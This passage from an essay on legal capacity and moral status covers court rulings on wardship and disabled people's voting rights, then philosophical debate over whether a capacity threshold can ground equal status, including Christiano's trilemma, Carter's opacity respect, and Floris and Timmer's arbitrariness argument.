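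Ireland's Supreme Court first ruled on the new law in 2026, in the case of a young woman it called Ava. The High Court had released her from wardship and given a professional representative broad power over her welfare and property, although her half-sister wanted to make the welfare decisions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) explains that Ava's solicitor took instructions only from the official who managed her affairs as a ward, despite some evidence that Ava wanted something else. As a ward, she could not legally instruct a solicitor herself, even in the case deciding how much authority she would regain. The Supreme Court accepted this but held that the official must, as far as possible, find out what she wants and tell the judge. It also found that the High Court had misapplied the law's principles, and the application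 will be heard again, according to Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court*.

### The right to vote

A court can divide authority over money or medical care into separate decisions, but it cannot divide a vote. Guardians also do not normally vote for the people in their care, so a person who loses the right to vote usually has nobody to vote in their place.

Hungary's constitution used to bar everyone under guardianship from voting. Alajos Kiss, who had manic depression and was under partial guardianship, could not vote in the 2006 parliamentary election. In *Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated his rights, because it had taken the vote from a whole group without considering anyone individually. But the court accepted that a state may try to ensure voters can understand the consequences of their choice.

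Hungary then let judges decide case by case whether to take away a person's right to vote. In *Bujdosó v. Hungary* (2013), a complaint by six people with intellectual disabilities, the UN disability committee found that removing the vote because of a disability is discrimination even after an individual assessment. The General Comment extends this to standing for election and serving on a jury.

The European court did not follow this approach when it ruled in February 2021 against two Danish men who had lost their legal capacity and, with it, the vote in national elections. Danish judges could remove legal capacity to stop someone from squandering money or being swindled, which has little to do with choosing a government. Denmark had also begun to let people in this position vote in local and European elections, but still excluded them from national ones.

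Three months later, the court ruled against María del Mar Caamaño Valle, a Spanish mother who wanted her disabled daughter to keep the right to vote. A Spanish judge had examined the daughter and concluded that she knew little about politics and was easily influenced. By the time of the court's ruling, a 2018 Spanish statute had already restored the vote to about 100,000 people, less than 0.3 per cent of the electorate.

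In 2022 the European court again condemned an automatic voting ban, this time in Bulgaria. Under its rulings, a state may still take away a person's vote after a proper individual assessment, which the UN committee would never allow.

The UN committee has the better argument. A test for signing a lease can protect Ben from debt, but voting badly does not endanger him, so a test for voting could only protect other people from his choice. Plenty of adults without disabilities know little about politics or vote as their spouses do, and no judge examines them. If ignorance is a good reason to remove the vote, everybody should be tested; otherwise, the daughter should not have been questioned.

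Age limits differ from mental tests because everyone is subject to them when young. A bright sixteen-year-old has to wait two years to vote, while a person who fails a mental test may never be allowed to.

Someone like Ada, who has no political views, gains little from the right to vote, but leaving her name on the register does no harm unless someone else votes in her name. In 2009 the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed that guardians should vote on behalf of people who cannot, so that those people's interests count equally. But nobody could tell whether a guardian had voted for Ada's interests or had used her vote for the guardian's own preferred candidate.

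### Power without a title

Abolishing the threshold removes the legal authority on which the domination objection depends. If Ruth signs a lease against Ben's wishes, she does so without authority, and he can tell the landlord that her signature is invalid. A guardian would have had legal authority to sign it.

Her practical power over Ben may hardly change, because he still relies on her to read his letters and explain his choices. Someone can appeal against a guardian's court order, but an informal supporter may leave no record. The UN committee saw this danger and urged states to combat both formal and informal substitute decision-making. It is hard to see how officials could combat the informal kind without visiting people's homes, but the committee also warned that support systems should not over-regulate disabled people's lives.

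Giving legal effect to what people seem to want can remove a safeguard. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court held that someone who lacks capacity to decide about their care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026). The ruling takes their wishes seriously, but once they count as having consented, the human right to liberty no longer covers their situation, and they lose the independent checks it guarantees to people in detention. Those checks matter because a resident who has learned not to complain may look content.

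Supporters therefore need watching as much as guardians do, preferably by someone who does not work for them or live with them. Ireland has independent advocates for this kind of work. By the end of 2025 they had helped 49 wards through the process of leaving wardship, according to the National Advocacy Service's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

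## Can any threshold be justified? The debate since 2011

The UN committee rejects every mental threshold for the authority to make decisions, but many philosophers still use one to explain why people have equal moral status. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, put the difficulty they face as three claims, which he called the status trilemma:

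1. A person's moral status depends on how far they have certain distinctive traits, such as rationality.
2. People have these traits to different degrees, and the differences are relevant to status.
3. All persons have equal status.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Cleo scores 6 and Dan scores 10 on the ten-point scale. If status depends on the score and the gap between their scores is relevant, Dan has a higher status than Cleo, so the third claim is false.

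Rawls gave up the first claim when he said that only reaching a minimum matters. Christiano thought this needed more explanation. In his view, a real threshold requires a huge difference in capacity between those just below the line and those on it, and hardly any between those on it and those far above. Rawls never showed that his two moral powers fit this pattern.

Someone could instead give up the second claim by arguing that the differences between people are too small to matter. Einstein's mind was much closer to an average adult's than an average adult's is to a dog's. But if status depends on rationality, a small difference in rationality should make a small difference in status. Christiano added that people can easily imagine larger differences, since believers have traditionally ranked God and the angels above humans partly because of their greater reason.

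### Carter's duty not to look

In 2011 the political philosopher Ian Carter proposed that respect explains why differences above the minimum do not count. Once someone has the basic capacities of an agent, he argued, respecting them means not acting on any closer assessment of those capacities. He called this opacity respect, because we treat the person's mind as opaque. For example, a polling clerk checks a voter's name but does not ask how well she understands inflation.

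Christiano objected to Carter's rule that we may examine people's capacities only to see whether they reach the minimum. If a second, higher threshold could bring a higher status, the rule would stop anyone from noticing. If no such threshold is possible, that fact already explains why everyone above the minimum is equal, and the duty not to look further adds nothing. Christiano also thought that Carter had shown only that we must treat people as if they were equals.

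Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, replied that people construct moral and political status, and that they ought to attach it to reaching the minimum, not to anyone's exact level. He does not deny that people above the minimum differ. On this view, the polling clerk is not ignoring some hidden ranking of Cleo and Dan, because status depends on how people ought to treat each other. This is a reasonable answer to the second objection but a weaker answer to the first, because people could also construct a status with several levels, and Carter still has to show that looking for those levels would be disrespectful.

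People often examine each other's capacities. Teachers grade essays, employers test applicants, and a surgeon has to find out whether a patient understands an amputation. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, distinguished two ways to limit the duty of opacity respect. It might apply only between the state and its citizens, or private individuals might also have to disregard each other's most basic capacities, while the state disregards some less basic ones as well. He later defended his account in *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect* against the objection that opacity is not always appropriate. Tests of competence suggest that the duty permits some assessment. The surgeon may check whether a patient understands enough to decide, as long as he does not rank her against his other patients.

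This duty does not protect people below the minimum. Ada, who has a radical cognitive disability, scores 1. Someone has to examine her to discover this, and once they find that she falls below the minimum, they no longer owe her Carter's kind of respect. His account plausibly explains why those who qualify should treat each other as equals, but not why the minimum should decide who is protected.

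### A point of view

If status depended on something that people either have or lack, their differences in rationality would not matter. In *Why we are moral equals*, Sher (2014) proposed subjectivity as this basis, meaning that each person has their own point of view. Cleo has a point of view just as Dan does, though his thoughts may be subtler than hers.

Ada has a point of view too if she can feel comfort and distress. Rex the dog also has one, so subjectivity alone would make humans and dogs equals. Sher could require a more sophisticated point of view, such as one that includes awareness of the past and future, but that awareness comes in degrees. Arneson argued in 2015 that subjectivity itself also comes in degrees.

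Christiano objected instead that having a point of view does not explain why others should care about it. A swindler may understand his victim's point of view and use that understanding to cheat her. Christiano concluded that a being must have great worth before its point of view can place others under heavy duties. But the swindler can also recognise that his victim is rational and still not care. Whatever trait gives people their status, someone can recognise it and be unmoved, so this is not a special problem for Sher.

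### Waldron on several capacities and whole lives

In *One Another's Equals* (2017), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that equality is based on four abilities, rather than any single characteristic, for which every human being has at least some potential: to reason, to direct one's own life, to act morally and to love. According to The New York Review of Books, he distinguished "continuous equality", which means that no human has more fundamental worth than another, from "distinctive equality", which adds that humans differ in fundamental worth from other animals.

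Ranking people is harder when several capacities count. If Dan reasons better and Cleo loves more steadily, neither is clearly ahead. But Dan might be ahead in all four, and Waldron must then say, as Rawls did, that differences within the range do not affect status. People ignore such differences in other cases. A village a mile inside Scotland is as fully subject to Scottish law as Edinburgh is, although it is much closer to England. This makes range properties seem less contrived, but it does not show where the range of moral equality should end, since history and treaties settled the Scottish border and nothing similar has settled this one.

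In *Hard and heart-breaking cases*, a lecture on profound disability, Waldron pointed out that people live along a trajectory. They appear as different kinds of human in infancy, childhood, maturity and old age. Illness, dementia or disability may also change them at any stage. If we judge whole lives rather than single moments, we can include a baby who will one day reason and a retired teacher with dementia who once did.

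Ada never reasons at any stage of her life, so Waldron has to rely on her unrealised potential. He then has the same difficulty as Lee, who credited every human being with a capacity for reason that some can never use. It is hard to know whether Ada ever had this potential, or to say why it should count if nothing could have developed it. A Christian can answer, as Vitoria did, that she bears the image of God, but that answer does not rest on any of the four capacities.

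### Why it is wrong to treat people as inferiors

In *Humanity without Dignity* (2017), Andrea Sangiovanni, another political philosopher, asked what is wrong with treating someone as an inferior, instead of looking for a trait that gives everyone equal worth. He answered that such treatment is wrong when it is cruel, because it attacks a person's ability to develop and keep a sense of who they are. People do this when they stigmatise someone, treat an adult as a child or use a person as a tool. Virginia's officials did all of these things to Carrie Buck when they classed her as feeble-minded, kept her in an institution and sterilised her for the public benefit.

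Buck's test score hardly matters on this account, since a slow reasoner can feel humiliation as deeply as a quick one. But a sense of self comes in degrees too, and some people keep theirs through treatment that would break others. Sangiovanni can reply that the attack is wrong even if the victim withstands it. Radical cognitive disability is a more serious problem for the account, because people who have it by definition have no self-consciousness to attack. Using Ada in a painful experiment would still be wrong, but for some other reason, such as her ability to suffer.

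### Christiano's own answer

Christiano tried to show that there is a large difference in capacity between animals and persons. Many animals pursue pleasure and avoid pain, and some follow something like social norms. An ape may protest when it gets less food than its neighbour, for example, but it does not propose a better rule for sharing. As far as he could tell, only rational beings understand values as values. They ask whether their aims are worth pursuing, revise them, and sometimes reform their societies as a result.

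From this he drew the principle that someone who can run their own life by values they understand does not exist merely for others to use. The principle does not involve comparing people. Cleo has this protection because of what she can do, and Dan's ability to do more does not weaken it. This is a good reason why the cleverest people are not permitted to use the rest. Christiano noticed a gap in the principle, which is that if a lifeboat cannot hold both Cleo and Dan, the person who reasons better might still have the stronger claim.

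Egalitarians also want everyone's welfare to count equally, and here Christiano saw two options. One accepts a modest inequality of status. He thought that well-being consists in enjoying things that are truly good, and that people need reason to grasp what is good, so it might be fitting for those who reason better to have somewhat better lives. They would gain only from using their reason, for example in appreciating art, and not from being stronger, better looking or more productive.

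Christiano leaned towards the other option, which treats differences in reason above the line as differences in talent. He imagined two people with the same education enjoying a Beethoven quartet, one of whom hears much more in it because of her greater rational capacity. If a drug could give the other listener the same capacity, it might be unfair to withhold it. Christiano argued that this would be puzzling if the better listener had a higher status, because we respond to status but have no duty to increase it, whereas it would make sense if she were simply luckier. On this view, if someone above the line has less rational capacity than others, that is a reason to offer them help.

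This is the most attractive defence of equality above a line, but it has an awkward implication. If unequal talents are unfair, perhaps we should, if we could, transfer some capacity from the better listener to the other. Christiano resisted this, partly because the better listener's capacities are part of her self. Other theories face the same problem. Most people think kidney disease is unfair to those who have it, but they do not conclude that the state may take kidneys from healthy people.

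The theory does much worse with Ada. Christiano argued that nobody owes a dog a treatment that would make it rational, because the treatment would replace the dog with a new kind of being. He also accepted that some human beings are not persons in his sense. If a drug could enable Ada to reason, his argument seems to imply that nobody would owe it to her, although the listener would have a claim to a drug that merely improved his enjoyment of Beethoven. Ada should have the stronger claim. Christiano did not think people should treat someone like Ada as they treat animals, but his reason was that her relatives love her, so her protection depends on other people's feelings.

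He also thought that even if people did differ in status, a state should not build its basic institutions on that difference. Citizens disagree about what is good and tend to judge in their own favour. Many would therefore see any official ranking of rationality as a way to advance one group's interests, and Goddard's grades of "feeble-mindedness" support this concern.

### Arbitrary lines and vague lines

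Even if Christiano is right that a new kind of capacity appears somewhere between apes and ordinary adults, he does not show exactly where full status begins. In 2025 Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer argued in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* that nobody can. Suppose full status begins at a score of 5. Someone who scores 4.9 then lacks it, despite being almost identical to someone who scores 5. We can ask why the line is not at 4.9 and, if it is moved there, why it is not at 4.8.

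The usual reply is that the line is only vague, not arbitrary. Floris and Timmer distinguish the two faults. A line is vague if some cases near it have no definite answer, even for someone who knows all the facts, while other cases do. It is arbitrary if nobody can justify putting it where it is. We can deal with vagueness by cautiously protecting everyone who might qualify, but we have to change the theory itself if the line is arbitrary. McMahan made such a change when he gave beings near his line an intermediate status.

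Floris and Timmer have two arguments against relying on vagueness. The first is that a vague range has boundaries of its own. Suppose it is unclear whether people who score from 4.5 to 5.5 have full status, while someone who scores 5.6 definitely has it. The boundaries at 4.5 and 5.5 then need a justification just as the original line did. A defender can answer that these boundaries are vague as well. The second argument is that a threshold without any cut-off points would spread over the whole scale, but this does not seem to follow. Red shades into orange with no last shade of red, yet some shades are clearly orange and not red.

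Their argument about the stakes is better. When a parent tells a child to play outside until dark, the exact minute matters little. But moral status can determine whether others may kill someone for their own benefit, and people have to decide the unclear cases. If they decide against someone who scores 5, they cannot justify the decision to that person, or to anyone else, by saying the line is vague.

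### Properties that do not come in degrees

Personhood might be a yes-or-no matter that depends on an underlying scale, just as whether water freezes depends on its temperature and whether a student passes depends on her mark. Floris and Timmer reply that we can explain where the line falls in the other two cases. Physics determines when water freezes, and examiners choose the pass mark. No law of nature makes personhood begin at 5 on the scale. If a social convention sets the line, a prejudiced society could put it wherever it liked.

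They make a similar objection to properties that do not depend on a scale. The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor held that every living thing has moral status because it preserves itself and pursues its own good. Even if a thing is either alive or not, someone has to say which abilities being alive requires, and Taylor's list included reproducing one's kind. A mule usually can't reproduce, but it is hard to believe that this affects its moral status. The objection is weaker here than against scales, because we can give a sensible answer to whether fertility matters but not to why 5 matters more than 4.9.

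Certain abilities might also produce something new only when combined in the right way. Floris and Timmer think this may be true of consciousness, but they know of no theory that explains which combination of abilities would suddenly produce autonomy or rational agency.

### Lines that serve a purpose

Some thresholds have a reason for being roughly where they are, including Wikler's line for competence and Rawls's minimum for taking part in a fair society. Nobody can say exactly how strong a sense of justice cooperation requires, but Rawls's minimum need not be twice as high, because people can cooperate perfectly well with less. Floris and Timmer's objection is therefore weaker against a threshold for a role, such as cooperating or making decisions, than against one that determines who has protection from harm.

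Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, apply Rawls's minimum to AI systems. They argue that a system could in principle have a sense of justice and a conception of its own good without feeling anything, and that such a system would be a person, though they do not think any current system qualifies. Some critics would also require a minimum level of feeling. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that any such level would be arbitrary, because feeling contributes nothing to fair cooperation. They add that grading persons by how much they feel would be worse, because it would create "a caste system" in which a human with dulled emotions ranked below others. Their reply is persuasive if the purpose of personhood is to decide who shares in the benefits and duties of cooperation. If its purpose is also to protect beings from harm, then the ability to suffer is relevant, and their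 argument does not protect a human who can suffer but cannot cooperate.

### A smaller step at the line

Since nobody can justify exactly where the line falls, Floris and Timmer conclude that less should depend on it. On their "moderate discontinuity view", beings just on either side of the line differ only moderately in status. A large difference in status between two beings on opposite sides must come mainly from their distance from the line.

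In the table below, status means how much a being's interests count. Everyone below the line at 5 has a status equal to their score. The figures for a large step follow Floris and Timmer's illustration, and the other figures above the line are invented.

| What happens at the line | Ada (scores 1) | Ben (scores 4) | Cleo (scores 6) | Dan (scores 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large step, equality above | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
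| Moderate step, equality above | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| No step, equality above | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate step, status still rising above | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

With a large step, Cleo's interests count two and a half times as much as Ben's. A moderate step reduces this to one and three quarters, and removing the step reduces it to one and a quarter. Shrinking or removing the step therefore helps Ben when his interests conflict with Cleo's. It helps Ada too, but with a moderate step her interests still count only a seventh as much as Cleo's. Anyone who thinks that burning Ada is as bad as burning Cleo will reject all four rules.

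Floris and Timmer's argument also has a gap, because they object to giving tiny differences in capacity large effects, but Ben and Cleo are two points apart on a ten-point scale, which is not tiny. Suppose that status rises steadily from 4 at Ben's score to 10 at Cleo's and then stays at 10. A tenth of a point now changes someone's status by only 0.3, yet Cleo's interests still count two and a half times as much as Ben's. A defender of this rule would need to explain why status rises so steeply between scores of 4 and 6, and could appeal to Christiano's claim that a new kind of capacity appears there. But the rule makes people who score between 4 and 6 unequal to one another and to everyone above them. Someone who scores 5, for example, has a status of 7.

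### Equality among persons and superiority over animals

Many people believe that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals. The higher rank might mean that a person's interests always take priority over an animal's, or only that they count for much more. In the second case, as Timmer points out, preventing a major harm to a mouse could justify a minor harm to a human adult.

Floris and Timmer argue that we cannot consistently hold both beliefs. They imagine a mouse, a dolphin, a three-year-old child and an adult, in increasing order of capacity, with the threshold between the dolphin and the child. Because the dolphin and the child are both close to the threshold, their status can differ only moderately. If the child and the adult are equals, the adult's status is only moderately higher than the dolphin's. We could rank the adult far above the dolphin only if we also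 ranked the adult above the child.

Hardly anyone will give up equality among persons, so Floris and Timmer think we should give up the strong superiority of persons over animals. Entertainment or a modest medical improvement would then not justify harming dolphins or great apes. Preserving their habitats could also outweigh the benefits of more farmland or tourism.

They state this conclusion too broadly. With a moderate step and equality above it, Cleo and Dan both count seven times as much as a being that scores 1. If a mouse scores 1, all people can rank far above it and still be equal to one another. The argument rules out strong superiority only over the animals closest to the line. That would still require large changes in how people treat apes and dolphins, but it would leave much of the ordinary hierarchy in place. The argument also does not apply to theories that base equality on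 species or family ties, though those have other problems.

### Kagan's graded rights

Kagan was willing to give up equal status in principle. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), he objected to the very idea of a sharp cutoff, wherever it falls. It is hard to see why a certain amount of autonomy should bring rights when slightly less brings none. He proposed that "any being with any degree of autonomy at all" should have some rights that a larger total benefit to others does not automatically override, and that greater autonomy should make these rights stronger.

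This avoids an arbitrary minimum, because a being with no autonomy has no choices for others to respect. Floris and Timmer reply that autonomy depends on memory, understanding and other abilities that come in degrees, and that nobody has explained how much of each a being needs to have any autonomy at all. They are right, but a being with barely any autonomy would also have very weak rights, so a mistake about where autonomy begins would do it little harm.

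The problem arises higher up the scale, where Dan's right not to be killed would be stronger than Cleo's. Rights could instead strengthen more and more slowly as autonomy increases, but this would only shrink the difference between Dan and Cleo. They would be equal only if every being with any autonomy had the same rights. But then the being Arneson imagined, which chooses its lunch once a decade and nothing else, would have the same status as an adult human. So would any animal that can choose between two foods. Someone who thinks all animals are equal may accept this, but it defeats the purpose of a theory that uses autonomy to rank persons above animals.

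Kagan defended using a few fixed levels of status in daily life instead of an exact scale. He thought that practical moral rules have to suit human limitations, including how little we know about other minds. Cleo and Dan could then share a level even if Dan ranks slightly higher under his theory.

Floris and Timmer object that fixed levels need thresholds, so the arbitrariness comes back. It is milder, though, since Kagan can admit that the lines are there for convenience. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also arbitrary, but it doesn't imply that a car going 31 is a different kind of thing. We can move such a line if it harms people. The bigger problem is that equality between Cleo and Dan would also become a matter of convenience, depending partly on our being bad at measuring minds. Arneson had already doubted that such a reason could replace a belief in equality.
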